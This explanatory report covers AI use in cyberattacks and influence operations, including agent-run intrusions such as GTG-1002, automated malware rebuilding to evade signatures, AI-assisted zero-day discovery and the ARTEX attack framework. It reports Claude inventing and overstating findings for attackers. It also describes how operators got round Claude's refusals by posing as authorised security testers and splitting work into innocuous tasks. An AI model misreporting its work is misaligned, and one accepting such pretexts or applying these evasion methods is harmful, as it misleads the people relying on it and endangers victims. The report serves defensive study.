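# AI in cyberattacks, influence campaigns and election manipulation, and how public institutions can respond

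## What are these threats, and who is able to see them?

People use artificial intelligence (AI) in two kinds of hostile online activity. In an intrusion, someone enters a computer system without authorisation, then usually moves through the network and steals data. An influence operation tries to sway public opinion while hiding who is behind it or otherwise deceiving people. Governments, criminals, commercial firms and lone activists did both long before AI could help. Most of the help now comes from language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, which can write computer code as readily as political commentary.

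Cyberattacks and influence campaigns overlap when attackers publish what they have stolen. In 2016 Russian military intelligence combined hacking with social media activity, articles that fake personas placed in mainstream outlets, and leaks through a third party. *Phase-based Tactical Analysis of Online Operations* (Nimmo and Hutchins, 2023) cites this operation as a reason to study hacking and propaganda together. Ten years later one person could attempt something similar. Anthropic, which develops Claude, described in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) a French-speaking activist who attacked European political parties and their software suppliers in spring 2026. The activist took about 140,000 records, including people's political opinions, from a campaign-management platform. The activist also built a search engine on the dark web, using stolen material and older leaks, that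 let visitors look up people affiliated with the targeted movement by name. The records were apparently genuine, and the harm came from exposing the people in them.

### How an intrusion proceeds

Security specialists think of an intrusion as a chain of stages, because a defender who blocks one stage can disrupt at least part of the attack. The first stage is scouting, in which the attackers list the target's employees, the machines it exposes to the internet and the software on those machines.

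Attackers then need a way in. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) summarises the break-ins that Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, investigated during 2025. Attackers entered through a software flaw in 32% of them, through a deceptive phone call in 11% and through a deceptive email in 6%. Some of these flaws are zero-days, which attackers find before the software's maker knows about them, so no patch exists. Mandiant estimates that attackers now start exploiting a flaw, on average, seven days before its patch comes out.

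Once inside, intruders look for passwords and access tokens that give them access to more machines. In one case Anthropic investigated, the intruders went from a single stolen developer token to full control of the victim's cloud systems in about three hours. Intruders then copy the data they want, such as mailboxes, customer databases or product designs.

What intruders do next depends on their motive. Criminals demand money to keep stolen data private or to unlock systems they have encrypted, and many now also destroy the backups so that the victim cannot restore everything. Spies want to stay in the network. In Mandiant's cases, the median intruder had 14 days in the network before anyone noticed, while the median in espionage cases was 122 days. Different groups can carry out different stages of an attack. Some specialise in entry and pass the access on to others. According to Kutscher,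 the median time between entry and hand-off fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025.

### How an influence operation proceeds

The steps in an influence campaign follow a looser order. Someone decides whom to persuade and of what, sets up false identities, produces content, distributes it and hopes that real people will share it. The content may be text, pictures or a deepfake, which is an image, audio clip or video made or altered with AI to show a real person doing or saying something they did not.

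Stoic, a political marketing firm in Tel Aviv, completed every stage but the last in 2024. KQED, a public broadcaster in San Francisco, reported that the firm's false accounts posed as Jewish students, African Americans and concerned citizens and posted about the war in Gaza. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, found that the people behind the accounts had used its models to write articles and comments and to invent biographies. Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, removed 510 Facebook accounts that it tied to the firm. According to Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops* (2024), about 500 accounts followed the firm's Facebook pages, roughly one for each false account.

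The hard part of an influence campaign is getting strangers to pick up its content, and cheap text does little to help. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review that an international panel of scientists writes for governments, notes that getting content in front of people often costs more than producing it. The number of posts therefore reflects a campaign's effort more than its influence. Nimmo and Hutchins give the example of Spamouflage, a large Chinese network whose posts typically drew no reaction from any account outside the network.

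### Agents, open-weight models and attribution

An AI agent is an AI model connected to tools. It can carry out a task over many steps, while a chatbot waits for a new instruction after each answer. In an intrusion, an agent can scan a network, process the results, try to break into one machine and move on to another if that fails. A suspected state-sponsored group used Claude this way in an espionage campaign in 2025, and by September 2026 Anthropic had found criminals and lone operators using the same method. People still chose the targets, reviewed the results and decided how to profit from them.

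OpenAI and Anthropic run their leading models on computers they control, so they can inspect how customers use them and close accounts. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it without the developer's supervision. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) put such models less than a year behind the leading closed ones, so an attacker who wants to avoid supervision gives up only a little capability.

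OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2025) describes a group of users, probably in China, who asked ChatGPT to correct the code of a tool for monitoring social media. The users said the tool sent reports about protests in the West to the Chinese security services. The code most often listed a version of Llama, Meta's open-weight model, as the model the tool ran on. OpenAI could see the users repairing the code but could not tell whether, or where, anyone ran it.

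Attribution is the judgement of who carried out an operation, with a stated degree of confidence. *Attributing Russian Information Influence Operations* (Smith, Pamment and colleagues, 2026) sorts the evidence into technical traces (server addresses, domain registrations), the operators' habits and methods, and context, such as timing and who stands to gain. An attribution may identify only a country, or it may identify an organisation, the government behind it, or the individuals who did the work. For instance, Anthropic traced a network of about 70 fabricated news sites to a French advertising agency, but could not confirm which clients had paid for the articles and found no evidence of government direction.

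Intrusions are often easier to attribute because attackers tend to reuse distinctive tools, but that advantage may be shrinking. Investigators used to take a sophisticated attack as a sign of a well-funded state, but Anthropic now considers sophistication an unreliable signal because individuals with AI can build what once took a team.

### Who sees which part

| Observer | Sees best | Usually misses |
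| --- | --- | --- |
| AI developers | Planning, code and text in preparation on their own models | What becomes of the output; work on other companies' models or on open-weight ones |
| Victims and security firms | Traces of the break-in inside the network | The attackers' preparation; intrusions that nobody notices |
| Social media platforms | Accounts, posts and login data on their own service | Related activity on other services |
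| Outside researchers and journalists | Public behaviour across many platforms | Login data and other private records |
| Intelligence agencies | The people and communications of selected groups | Groups outside their priorities |

OpenAI's *Influence and cyber operations* (2024) places AI developers in the middle of an operation, after the operators have acquired email addresses and accounts but before they release finished posts or malware. A developer can therefore catch some operations before they reach anyone. However, Anthropic says it loses sight of an influence operation once it goes live, and depends on public reporting and other companies' data to learn what happened to the material.

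Three companies each uncovered part of an Iranian operation known as Storm-2035. In August 2024 Microsoft exposed a set of the operation's websites. Using that lead, OpenAI found ChatGPT accounts whose users were also writing posts for X and Instagram. Meta then confirmed that the Instagram account was linked to a 2021 Iranian campaign aimed at users in Scotland. Nobody had publicly connected the two campaigns before, and probably none of the three companies could have done so from its own records alone.

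The victim is the first who could detect an intrusion, but often notices nothing. Organisations found the first evidence themselves in 52% of Mandiant's investigations in 2025, up from 43% a year earlier. Some spies have stayed in network equipment for nearly 400 days. Under a standard policy of deleting logs after 90 days, the record of how they got in is gone by then. Official statistics also miss intrusions that victims don't notice. In the British government's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026*, 43% of businesses reported a breach or attack within the previous 12 months, but the survey counts only what organisations noticed and were willing to report.

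Even a thorough search of the victim's network may not reveal whether the attacker used AI, because a stolen password works the same way however the thief obtained it. Malware that contacts an AI model while running is an exception, and Google's researchers have found some.

Pooling this evidence would help, but most of those who hold it have reasons not to share it. The NATO StratCom COE, a research centre in Riga that studies influence operations, describes these reasons. Platforms want to protect users' privacy, their own detection methods and their commercial secrets. The centre also argues that it suits platforms to present each operation as an isolated anomaly when the fault may lie in how their services work. Intelligence agencies need a legal ground to investigate, and they concentrate on a few persistent adversaries. If they publish technical evidence, they may lose the access that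 produced it, and exposing their methods can lead to deaths. Outside researchers have fewer such worries but less to share, because platforms restricted their access to data in 2024 and 2025, as Smith and colleagues point out.

Attackers also hide their activity. Some use different AI models for different steps, so no single developer has the full record. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) reports that a Chinese influence operator used multiple models this way. Others use AI accounts stolen from legitimate customers, so the developer's logs point to the wrong person.

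Much of the public evidence about AI misuse comes from threat reports, in which companies publish accounts of misuse they found and stopped. Each report covers a selection of cases from a sample of unknown size. Anthropic describes its published cases as the most notable and novel it has found, not as typical misuse. Threat reports can therefore show that somebody has used a method, but they are poor evidence of how common it is.

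### The first threat reports, 2024

OpenAI was the first AI developer to publish such reports, beginning on 14 February 2024 in partnership with Microsoft. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI by state-affiliated threat actors* (2024) named five groups, two linked to China and one each to Iran, North Korea and Russia. The groups had used OpenAI's models to look up public information, translate documents, find coding errors and draft text probably meant for deceptive emails. OpenAI judged that GPT-4, its best model at the time, offered "only limited, incremental capabilities" beyond what people could already do with public tools. Fortune (2024) reported that Microsoft similarly described one Chinese group's "limited exploration" of the technology. Investigators now use the term "uplift" for how much more an attacker achieves with AI than without it, in speed, scale or depth, and in these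 cases the uplift was small.

The first report on influence operations, OpenAI's *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (2024), followed on 30 May. It covered five operations: two Russian, one Chinese, one Iranian, and one run by Stoic. The operators used AI to produce more text with fewer language errors, and some used it to reply to their own posts to look popular. Some carelessly published the models' refusal messages. None of the operations got past the second of six levels on the Breakout Scale, which measures how far an operation spreads beyond its own accounts. Ben Nimmo, co-author of the 2023 paper on the stages of online operations and by then an investigator at OpenAI, said in a story on the public radio station WFDD that the operators still faced "the old problem of how to get people to fall for it".

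By October, OpenAI had disrupted more than 20 operations that year, and it again saw no meaningful breakthrough in creating malware or building an audience. An Iranian group known for attacks on water systems had asked ChatGPT for the default passwords of industrial equipment, the kind of information attackers used to find with a search engine. The case in the October report that reached the most people on social media was a hoax about the use of AI.

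A developer has an obvious interest in reporting that misuse of its product achieves little, so how far to trust these findings depends on who else supports them. Meta, which could see how influence operations were distributed, reported in the same week of May 2024 that AI had not affected its ability to disrupt them. The corroboration on intrusions was weaker because it came from Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI.

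OpenAI described another exception, this one an influence campaign, in its February 2025 report. Before a summit in Peru in late 2024, Chinese operators used ChatGPT to produce Spanish-language articles critical of the United States, and mainstream news outlets in Latin America ran them. At least one carried a "sponsored" label, so the operators had apparently paid to reach readers, which AI could not do for them.

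By September 2026, the picture from 2024 had changed more for cyberattacks than for influence campaigns. Anthropic still found that most of the propaganda it traced drew little or no authentic response, and that it spread most widely where state broadcasters carried it. But in most of the intrusion cases Anthropic published that month, AI was carrying out or coordinating the attack.

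## What does AI do in a cyberattack, step by step?

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic discovered that hackers were using Claude Code, its AI agent for programmers, to break into companies and government agencies. It described the campaign that November in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). Anthropic named the group GTG-1002 and judged that the Chinese state sponsored it. The group attacked about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries. Anthropic said the group got into "a handful" of them.

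### How the GTG-1002 campaign worked

The hackers had built software that split an attack into small jobs, such as scanning a network or testing a stolen password, and gave each job to a Claude agent. The software tracked the results and used them to set the next job. Google's threat researchers call programs like this agentic offensive frameworks. The agents worked mostly with open-source tools that security professionals use to test their clients' defences, so the hackers needed little malware of their own.

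Anthropic trains Claude to refuse this kind of work. The operators posed as employees of security firms doing authorised tests, and each job they gave Claude looked legitimate on its own. The deception worked long enough for them to launch the campaign, but the sustained activity eventually triggered Anthropic's detection systems.

Anthropic divided the campaign into six stages:

| Stage | What Claude did | What people did |
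| --- | --- | --- |
| Choosing targets | Very little | Picked the organisations and set up the false pretext |
| Scouting | Mapped several targets' networks at once and looked for weak points | Gave the initial instructions |
| Breaking in | Found a flaw, wrote code to exploit it and tested that code | Reviewed the findings and approved the attack |
| Moving through the network | Collected passwords and certificates, and worked out what each one opened | Approved their use, especially on sensitive systems |
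| Taking data | Searched databases and sorted the contents by intelligence value | Approved what to take |
| Keeping records | Wrote up everything it had found and done | Used the notes to resume work or hand it over |

Human supervision took little time, as two examples show. In one, Claude worked for one to four hours to find a flaw, exploit it and explore the network, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing and approving the work. In the other, Claude spent two to six hours in a victim's database, where it copied account details, created a hidden account for later access and sorted the stolen data. A person spent five to twenty minutes reviewing that work.

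Anthropic's most quoted figure is its estimate that AI carried out 80 to 90% of the campaign's "tactical" work, meaning the hands-on steps of the attack. The company based this estimate on the number, pace and pattern of requests. At the peak, Claude received thousands of requests, several per second, which is faster than a person could type them.

The 80 to 90% figure is the AI's share of the work, not the share of attacks that succeeded. People did the other 10 to 20%, which included the decisions to attack a system, use stolen passwords and remove data. Anthropic also described the campaign as "largely executed without human intervention at scale", which is hard to reconcile with its own list of the approvals people gave.

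The group obtained useful material from the networks it did get into. At one technology company, Claude searched internal systems and picked out proprietary information. Anthropic found signs that the group later passed its access to other teams, who could stay in the networks longer.

Claude also slowed the operation down by often overstating its results and sometimes inventing them. It reported passwords that didn't work and presented publicly available information as an important discovery. The operators had to check everything, which Anthropic considered an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Some attackers have since automated the checking. In its September 2026 report, Anthropic described a Russian-speaking criminal group whose system retested each finding to confirm that it gave working access before adding it to a report.

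### The dispute over Anthropic's account

Many security specialists were unimpressed. Murray (2025), in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, objected that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise. These are traces, such as the addresses of the attackers' servers, that other organisations can look for in their own networks. Without them, a company could not tell whether GTG-1002 had attacked it too. CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, and its foreign partners had published detailed indicators for another Chinese espionage campaign.

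A critic quoted in The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* wanted to know what information the hackers had taken, who was at risk and how a response team could recognise an AI agent in its network. Anthropic had notified affected organisations and shared information with authorities and industry partners. That may have helped the people it contacted, but it gave outsiders no way to check Anthropic's account.

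Others suspected a sales pitch. Daniel Card, a security researcher quoted in heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack*, called the announcement "a marketing stunt". Anthropic had used the same report to argue that Claude's abilities make it crucial for cyber defence. The Stack also pointed to a 2024 incident in which Jason Clinton, then Anthropic's head of security, claimed that one of its models could find complex vulnerabilities with very simple instructions. Clinton backed down after the researcher Sean Heelan pointed out that the model appeared to have invented both the flaw and the fix.

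Anthropic's commercial motive is a good reason to want outside evidence, but it doesn't explain everything in the report. The company also admitted that spies had deceived Claude and that Claude then gave them false results, neither of which makes Claude look good.

Critics also questioned how autonomous the attack had been. Katerina Mitrokotsa, a cybersecurity professor at the University of St. Gallen, told Live Science that it looked like "a hybrid model" in which AI coordinated the work under human direction (*Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack*). Anthropic's description of the stages largely supports this. Another expert in the same article thought several details "ring true", including the invented findings and how few break-ins succeeded. Murray suggested the invented findings might explain the low success rate. He also found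 the basic claim unsurprising, because many tasks in an intrusion resemble the programming that Claude Code was built to do.

In June 2026, *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) compared GTG-1002 with other users whom Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity. It reported that the group had compromised government and critical infrastructure targets in multiple countries. It counted 30 attack techniques for GTG-1002, against a median of 16, but several low-risk users had tried more than 30. GTG-1002 stood out because its software linked the techniques and let Claude choose the next move. These details make the original claim more precise, but they come from the same company and the same records.

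MITRE, a US non-profit that maintains a widely used catalogue of attackers' methods, now has an entry for the campaign that describes the group as having a "likely China nexus". The entry draws on Anthropic's account, so it is not independent confirmation. Anthropic never published the evidence behind its attribution, and by September 2026 it was attributing the campaign to a "suspected" state-sponsored group. Its report that month included indicators of compromise for several newer cases, which addresses Murray's complaint for those cases only.

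Investigators working inside victims' networks have since provided better evidence for the general claim. *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (SiliconANGLE, 2026) reports that Mandiant traced the theft of thousands of login credentials to a group of AI agents that took under six hours. The attacker had broken into an organisation's cloud systems, then assembled the agents from a coding chatbot and a set of written instructions. The agents fixed their own technical problems without an operator. Mandiant belongs to Google, which also sells AI and security services, but its evidence did not depend on Anthropic's records. It makes the method Anthropic described much more believable, although the details of what Claude did for GTG-1002 still depend on Anthropic's account.

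### Rebuilding malware after detection

GTG-1002 used mostly existing tools, but a group that Anthropic calls GTG-20006 made its own and used AI to keep them hidden. Anthropic links GTG-20006 to Russian state espionage because of its targets, its methods and a Russian-speaking operator. The company notes that public reporting connects the group to Midnight Blizzard, a Russian espionage group.

Security software recognises much of the malware it blocks by its signature, a pattern found in a program that somebody has already identified as malicious. After one analyst writes a signature, the security company can send it to all its customers. The attackers then have to change their program. This used to take a skilled programmer's time, so each detection gave the defenders a pause before the next version appeared.

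GTG-20006 automated the work of keeping its malware undetected. AI agents monitored whether known security products could detect the group's malware. When a product flagged a program, the agents modified and rebuilt it repeatedly until it was no longer detected. The group then put the new version on disposable servers, ready for use against victims. People stepped in mainly to improve the agents' instructions.

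Rebuilding the malware now takes the attackers little more than computing time. Defenders are still slower, because someone has to find a copy of the new version, analyse it, write a signature and distribute it. By then the attackers may have moved on to another version. GTG-20006 also designed some of its malware to stop security updates on the victim's computer, so a new signature might never arrive. Anthropic concluded that AI had "inverted the cost back onto defenders" and that attackers could, "at least in theory", outrun them.

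The problem is most serious for defenders who rely on signatures alone. A rebuilt program still has to steal passwords or send data out of the network, and defenders can watch for that behaviour. Rebuilding the malware also didn't hide some of the group's other methods, such as abusing the normal sign-in process of cloud email services to export whole mailboxes. An unfamiliar device on an account or a sudden bulk export can reveal an intruder.

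GTG-20006 targeted more than 20 organisations, many of them in Ukraine's government and armed forces. It took email records from at least eight organisations and more than 300,000 national identity records from a government technology authority in North Africa. It also stole the software development kit for a drone's vision system and spent several days working out how the product was built.

To reach people indirectly, the group broke into at least three companies that run hotel Wi-Fi and redirected guests to pages that offered malware. Microsoft also described this method in a July 2026 report, so that part of the case has support from outside Anthropic.

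Other attackers use AI to disguise malware in simpler ways. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) examines two programs, CANFAIL and LONGSTREAM, that suspected Russian groups used against Ukrainian organisations. Both contained large amounts of harmless code added only to make them look ordinary. LONGSTREAM checked the computer's daylight saving setting in 32 places. CANFAIL contained comments identifying blocks of code that the program never used. A person trying to hide something would have little reason to write such comments, and Google took them as a sign that a language model had produced the filler on request.

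### Finding new flaws

In the same publication, Google reported a more worrying use of AI. It had found an exploit, or attack code, for a zero-day flaw and believed that criminals had developed the exploit with AI, the first such case it had identified. The flaw was in a popular open-source tool for administering computer systems. It let an attacker who already had a valid username and password skip two-factor authentication, the extra check that many services require after a password.

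Google inferred from the code that the criminals had used AI. It had no record of a conversation between them and an AI model, and did not believe they had used its own model, Gemini. The script contained long teaching-style explanations, detailed help menus and tidy, textbook-style formatting, all typical of text from a language model. It also included an invented severity score for the flaw, which had not been reported and so had not been through the standard process that produces official scores.

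The type of flaw also suggested the use of AI. Automated testing tools are good at finding mistakes that crash a program or let dangerous input through. Here, the code ran as written, but the programmer had built in an exception that defeated the security check. Finding such a mistake requires some understanding of what the code was supposed to do, and Google argues that language models have become good at this.

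Google said it had "high confidence" that AI had helped both to find the flaw and to write the exploit. The evidence that AI helped write the exploit is stronger. A model probably wrote the script, since it contains teaching-style comments and a made-up score, but a person could have found the flaw and then asked a model to write the code. People found logical errors of this kind long before language models existed.

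The criminals had planned to use the exploit against many victims at once. Google alerted the software's maker and thinks it may have prevented the attack. The criminals' own mistakes probably helped, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026).

Anthropic had more direct evidence about GTG-10007 because it could see the work on its own service. The Chinese-speaking operators probably lived in Changsha, in Hunan province, and two were undergraduates at a university in Hunan. One had interned at a Chinese security company and was interviewing for an offensive hacking job at another.

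The group used Claude to search for flaws around the clock, including while its members were away. It concentrated on security products and network appliances, which many organisations place between their internal systems and the internet. The process had several steps:

1. The operators obtained the software from inside a product and loaded it into a tool that turns machine code into something closer to readable code.
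2. AI agents read through the code and suggested where a flaw might be, using a collection of notes on earlier findings.
3. The agents wrote code to exploit the suspected flaw and tried it on a copy of the product in the group's own laboratory.
4. If the attempt failed, they revised the code and tried again. If it worked, the exploit went into the group's private collection.

One of these workflows produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month. Some may have been false, since Claude had often invented results for GTG-1002. However, GTG-10007 required its agents to supply evidence, and the laboratory tests could expose a false finding. The group confirmed several previously unknown flaws in one major security product this way. Anthropic's records thus show AI taking part in the discovery of flaws, whereas Google had to infer this from a finished script.

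It is less clear how much the new flaws helped the group break in. GTG-10007 targeted about 50 organisations and, at several government bodies, tried to exploit the appliances it had studied. It stole student data from an education-technology company, entered a retailer's live systems and retrieved citizens' records from a government agency in Southeast Asia. Anthropic did not link any of these three cases to a newly discovered flaw, and reported that the group sometimes got in through weak passwords or management pages left open to the internet.

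A security update can reveal the flaw it fixes to anyone who compares the old and new versions of the software, so attackers often don't need a zero-day. *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'* (Matthews, 2026) describes an AI system called exploit_agent that Google's researchers found on an exposed server. It examined new updates, worked out which flaws they fixed and wrote attacks for computers that had not yet installed the updates. It could then launch those attacks without a person directing each step.

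Kelli Vanderlee, a senior analyst at Google, told Information Age that this was the first attacker Google had identified using language models to automate the whole sequence, from discovering the flaw to gaining unauthorised access (*Google uncovers AI hacks with no human input*, 2026). In the May case, Google had seen signs of AI only in the discovery and the code. The server also held data stolen from victims, but Google did not disclose how many organisations the operator had successfully attacked.

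### Degrees of autonomy

In the cases that OpenAI and Microsoft published in early 2024, AI was mostly an adviser. Since then attackers have delegated more of the work, to different degrees:

| Role of AI | What AI does | What people do | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adviser | Answers questions, translates, corrects code | Carry out the attack | State-linked groups in OpenAI's first threat report |
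| Toolmaker | Writes malware or exploits | Decide where and when to use them | The zero-day exploit Google reported in May 2026 |
| Directed operator | Runs commands in a victim's network | Direct the work throughout | An attacker Anthropic identified in June 2025 |
| Supervised operator | Completes whole stages of an attack | Approve the most important steps | GTG-1002 |
| Unattended operator | Carries out and repeats a task by itself | Build the system and set its goal | exploit_agent; GTG-20006's malware rebuilding |

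The same group can use AI in different roles for different tasks. GTG-20006 left agents to rebuild its malware unattended, but directed Claude more closely when it ran commands on victims' computers. GTG-10007's agents looked for flaws day and night, while its members took part in the intrusions. Using AI to work inside a victim's network remains uncommon. Only 6.5% of the banned accounts that Guru and colleagues studied had used a model to move from one machine to another.

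Malware can act unattended too. PROMPTSPY, a spying program for Android phones, sends a description of what is on the screen to one of Google's Gemini models. The model sends back the next tap or swipe, and the malware performs it. Google Threat Intelligence Group found that the program receives its goal separately, so its operators could use it for different purposes.

In most of these cases, people chose the targets, or at least the kind of target, and decided what to do with the stolen data. GTG-1002's operators also approved each move from scouting to attack. The operator of exploit_agent gave up that approval but still seems to have preferred certain targets, because server records showed a particular interest in French media, entertainment and education websites.

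Public descriptions of autonomy can obscure these decisions. In April 2026, Sandra Joyce, who leads Google's threat intelligence work, said that fully agentic attacks on a mass scale were not yet widely seen (Mitchell, 2026, *Google flags urgency as AI reshapes cyber threats*). In November, Google announced that "the era of autonomous attacks has arrived" and rated the threat at "Stage 5". *Google* (Mancini, 2026), an article for The Hill, explains that this means AI carries out several stages of an attack with at least one human operator involved. An attack can therefore meet Google's definition while a person still supervises it.

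### Why autonomy is different from harm

An attack that runs with little human involvement may still fail against most of its targets. GTG-1002 received the highest possible score, 100, on the scale that Guru and colleagues use to rate the risk from an attacker's use of AI, yet it entered only a handful of its roughly 30 targets. The scale measures how concerning the use of AI is and isn't meant to predict whether an attack will succeed. The damage also depends on what the intruders find and what they do with it. GTG-20006 took its 300,000 identity records after stealing login details for the authority's remote-access system, a method much older than AI agents.

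Some of the work AI does unattended causes little direct damage. GTG-10007 had thirteen highly autonomous agents that collected material on a schedule, but most of that material was public, including US military and government documents.

Removing people can also make an attack less effective. A human reviewer catches false results before the group wastes time on them, and may notice when the activity becomes too conspicuous. Google found that some AI-written exploits failed and that autonomous tools often left traces that security teams could recognise. The company expects both weaknesses to shrink as the technology improves.

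Autonomy is dangerous mainly because it lets one operator attack many targets. Even a low success rate can produce many victims if each attempt costs almost nothing, particularly when thousands of organisations have the same unrepaired flaw. John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google Threat Intelligence Group, says attackers still mostly use known weaknesses, but much faster and on a much larger scale. In August 2026, for example, attackers used language models to test known flaws in PaperCut, a print-management program, and to compile lists of targets. They then attacked hundreds of organisations.

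## How did automated attack tools spread to criminals and lone activists?

In August 2025 Anthropic reported that one criminal had used Claude Code to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers, emergency services, government bodies and religious institutions. The criminal threatened to publish the stolen data rather than encrypting the victims' files, and sometimes demanded more than $500,000. Claude scouted networks, collected passwords, helped decide which files to take and wrote the ransom notes. It also studied the victims' finances to suggest how much to demand. Anthropic thought the operation would otherwise have needed a team. Victims may have paid much less than the criminal demanded.

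Anthropic published this case about three months before it described the espionage campaign GTG-1002, so criminals had not learned the method from spies. In 2026 it described GTG-50014, a set of affiliates of the extortion group ShinyHunters. These affiliates carried out breaches in hours, while victims often take days to notice an intruder, so the attack can be over long before they start looking. The French-speaking activist who attacked European political parties that spring wanted to expose people rather than make money, but also accomplished a lot alone.

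By then, attackers were using AI against many more targets. The DFIR Report's *Bissa Scanner Exposed* (2026), published in April, describes a server that an attacker had left open to the internet. The attacker had used Claude Code and OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, to help run an automated search for websites with a known flaw called React2Shell. The system scanned millions of targets, tried to break in, scored the results and collected any passwords or keys it found. It confirmed more than 900 successful break-ins, fewer than one per thousand targets. The attacker then sorted through the victims and checked the stolen data before going further.

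These attackers had to set up their own systems. In the summer of 2026 a Chinese developer put a ready-made one online for free.

### What ARTEX does

ARTEX is a framework that uses AI agents to carry out cyberattacks. Its developer, who used the name Autumn-27, published it on GitHub, a code-sharing website. The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026) dates the release to July 2026. Some news reports give August, which is when the FBI says attackers began using it.

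The developer presented ARTEX as a tool for penetration testing, in which a company pays specialists to attack its systems and report the weaknesses. The user describes a goal in ordinary language, and ARTEX divides the work among several AI agents, which write and run the commands for each step, from scouting the target to copying its data. According to TechRadar's *Hundreds of copies of Chinese-made ARTEX hacking tools leaked online*, the developer had already written a popular program for finding and scanning an organisation's computers, and ARTEX added AI agents to it.

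ARTEX has no AI model of its own, so the user connects one. In ABC News' *What is ARTEX* (2026), Adam Meyers of the US security company CrowdStrike compares the model to a car's engine and a program like ARTEX to the body and wheels. ARTEX works with Claude and OpenAI's models, but attackers have mostly chosen Chinese ones. The FBI found that cheap Flash models from China's DeepSeek were the most common, partly because they had no visible safeguards against this use. A company like Anthropic can close an attacker's account, but the attacker can then connect ARTEX to a different model.

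Within ten weeks, between 1,500 and 2,000 GitHub users had starred the project, which is roughly like bookmarking it. Many may have been security professionals or just curious.

### The South Korean banks

ARTEX became widely known after attacks on South Korean financial institutions in late September and early October. CrowdStrike's *Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance* (2026), published on 7 October, confirmed that the attacker had taken data. The FBI later said that about 67,000 people had their personal information stolen.

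The attacker entered one bank through a service that loan brokers used to make enquiries, and another through a mobile system for employees. The attacker mainly used a DeepSeek model, alongside Claude Code and Grok, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI. CrowdStrike learned this partly from folders the attacker had left open to the internet, which contained instructions to the AI, records of its sessions and ARTEX settings. Censys, a company that scans the internet for exposed computers, later found that the folders had been open since mid-August, more than a month before the bank breaches.

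CrowdStrike thought the attacker spoke Chinese and wanted money. *Chinese-speaking hacker possibly linked to AI-driven attacks on S. Korean banks* (The Korea Times, 2026) reported that assessment without naming the attacker. *CrowdStrike links South Korean bank breaches to AI tools* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the attacker might be a 26-year-old in Guangdong province, but that CrowdStrike could not confirm the link. A spokesperson for China's foreign ministry denied any knowledge of the attacks. A lone criminal may have broken into several banks, but nobody has publicly established the attacker's identity or whether they had help.

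The banks responded by promising to spend more on AI-powered security. CrowdStrike's view, reported for the Korea Herald by Moon (2026) in *AI gave the hacker the tools, weak security opened the door*, was less flattering to the banks, and the two known entry points support it. Banks usually guard their main systems closely but pay less attention to a portal for brokers or an app for staff. Greig (2026), in *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’*, quotes an FBI list of the systems ARTEX is good at exploiting, which includes both kinds. A human attacker might not bother to check every neglected portal, but AI agents can do so with little effort.

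### Why withdrawing the code did not stop its use

On 8 October, the day after CrowdStrike's report, the developer removed ARTEX from public view. The Wall Street Journal identified the developer as Li Puhua, a Chinese cybersecurity engineer. In a statement on GitHub, the developer said ARTEX was meant for learning, research and authorised testing, denied responsibility for crimes committed with it, and promised to stop releasing public updates.

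By then other people had complete copies. ARTEX runs on the user's own computers and uses another company's AI, so its developer could not disable it by shutting down a service or closing accounts. Removing the original only made it slightly harder for newcomers to find. The FBI found archived copies, modified versions and a commercial edition called ARTEX PRO still in circulation. Other developers released versions in new languages, which helped people who could not read the original Chinese interface. Cox (2026), in *‘The Code Is Already Copied Everywhere’*, spoke to several people who were still distributing the code in late November.

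The end of official updates may matter more over time, since unmaintained software gradually stops working with newer systems. But anyone with the code can maintain it, and some distributors have already modified it.

Censys counted 1,465 computers running ARTEX with its control panel exposed to the internet (Lake, *ARTEX*, 2026). These were working installations that outsiders could detect, not downloadable files, so news reports that called them "leaked copies" were misleading. About 650 belonged to two groups of identically configured machines, which left roughly 815 distinct installations.

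Censys said that not all of these computers were malicious. It found at least one other tool common in cyberattacks on 155 of them, about a tenth of the total. This doesn't show how many belonged to criminals, because penetration testers use some of the same tools and a criminal might use ARTEX alone. The count would also miss a careful attacker, because ARTEX doesn't need a public control panel. In its alert, the FBI gave a higher figure for early November, over 1,600, and warned that the real total is probably much larger. Greig reports that this number also came from Censys, so it does not independently confirm the first count.

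### State-linked groups take it up

Events in the following weeks were the clearest sign that the withdrawal had failed. Microsoft was investigating a group it calls Storm-0940, which it considers aligned with the Chinese government. The group had been using ARTEX since September to break into the cloud systems of government bodies and companies. In *AI-driven, large-scale nation-state campaign using ARTEX enables supply chain compromise* (2026), Microsoft also blamed the group for an attack on ConnectWise, an American company that makes software for managing other companies' computers.

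ConnectWise sells a service that backs up data in Microsoft 365 and Google Workspace, which requires permission to enter each customer's account. The attackers stole credentials that belonged to the service and used them to try to enter the customers' systems. Security specialists call this a supply chain attack, because a single break-in at a supplier can give attackers access to all its customers. ARTEX helped the group make these attempts much faster than people could have by hand.

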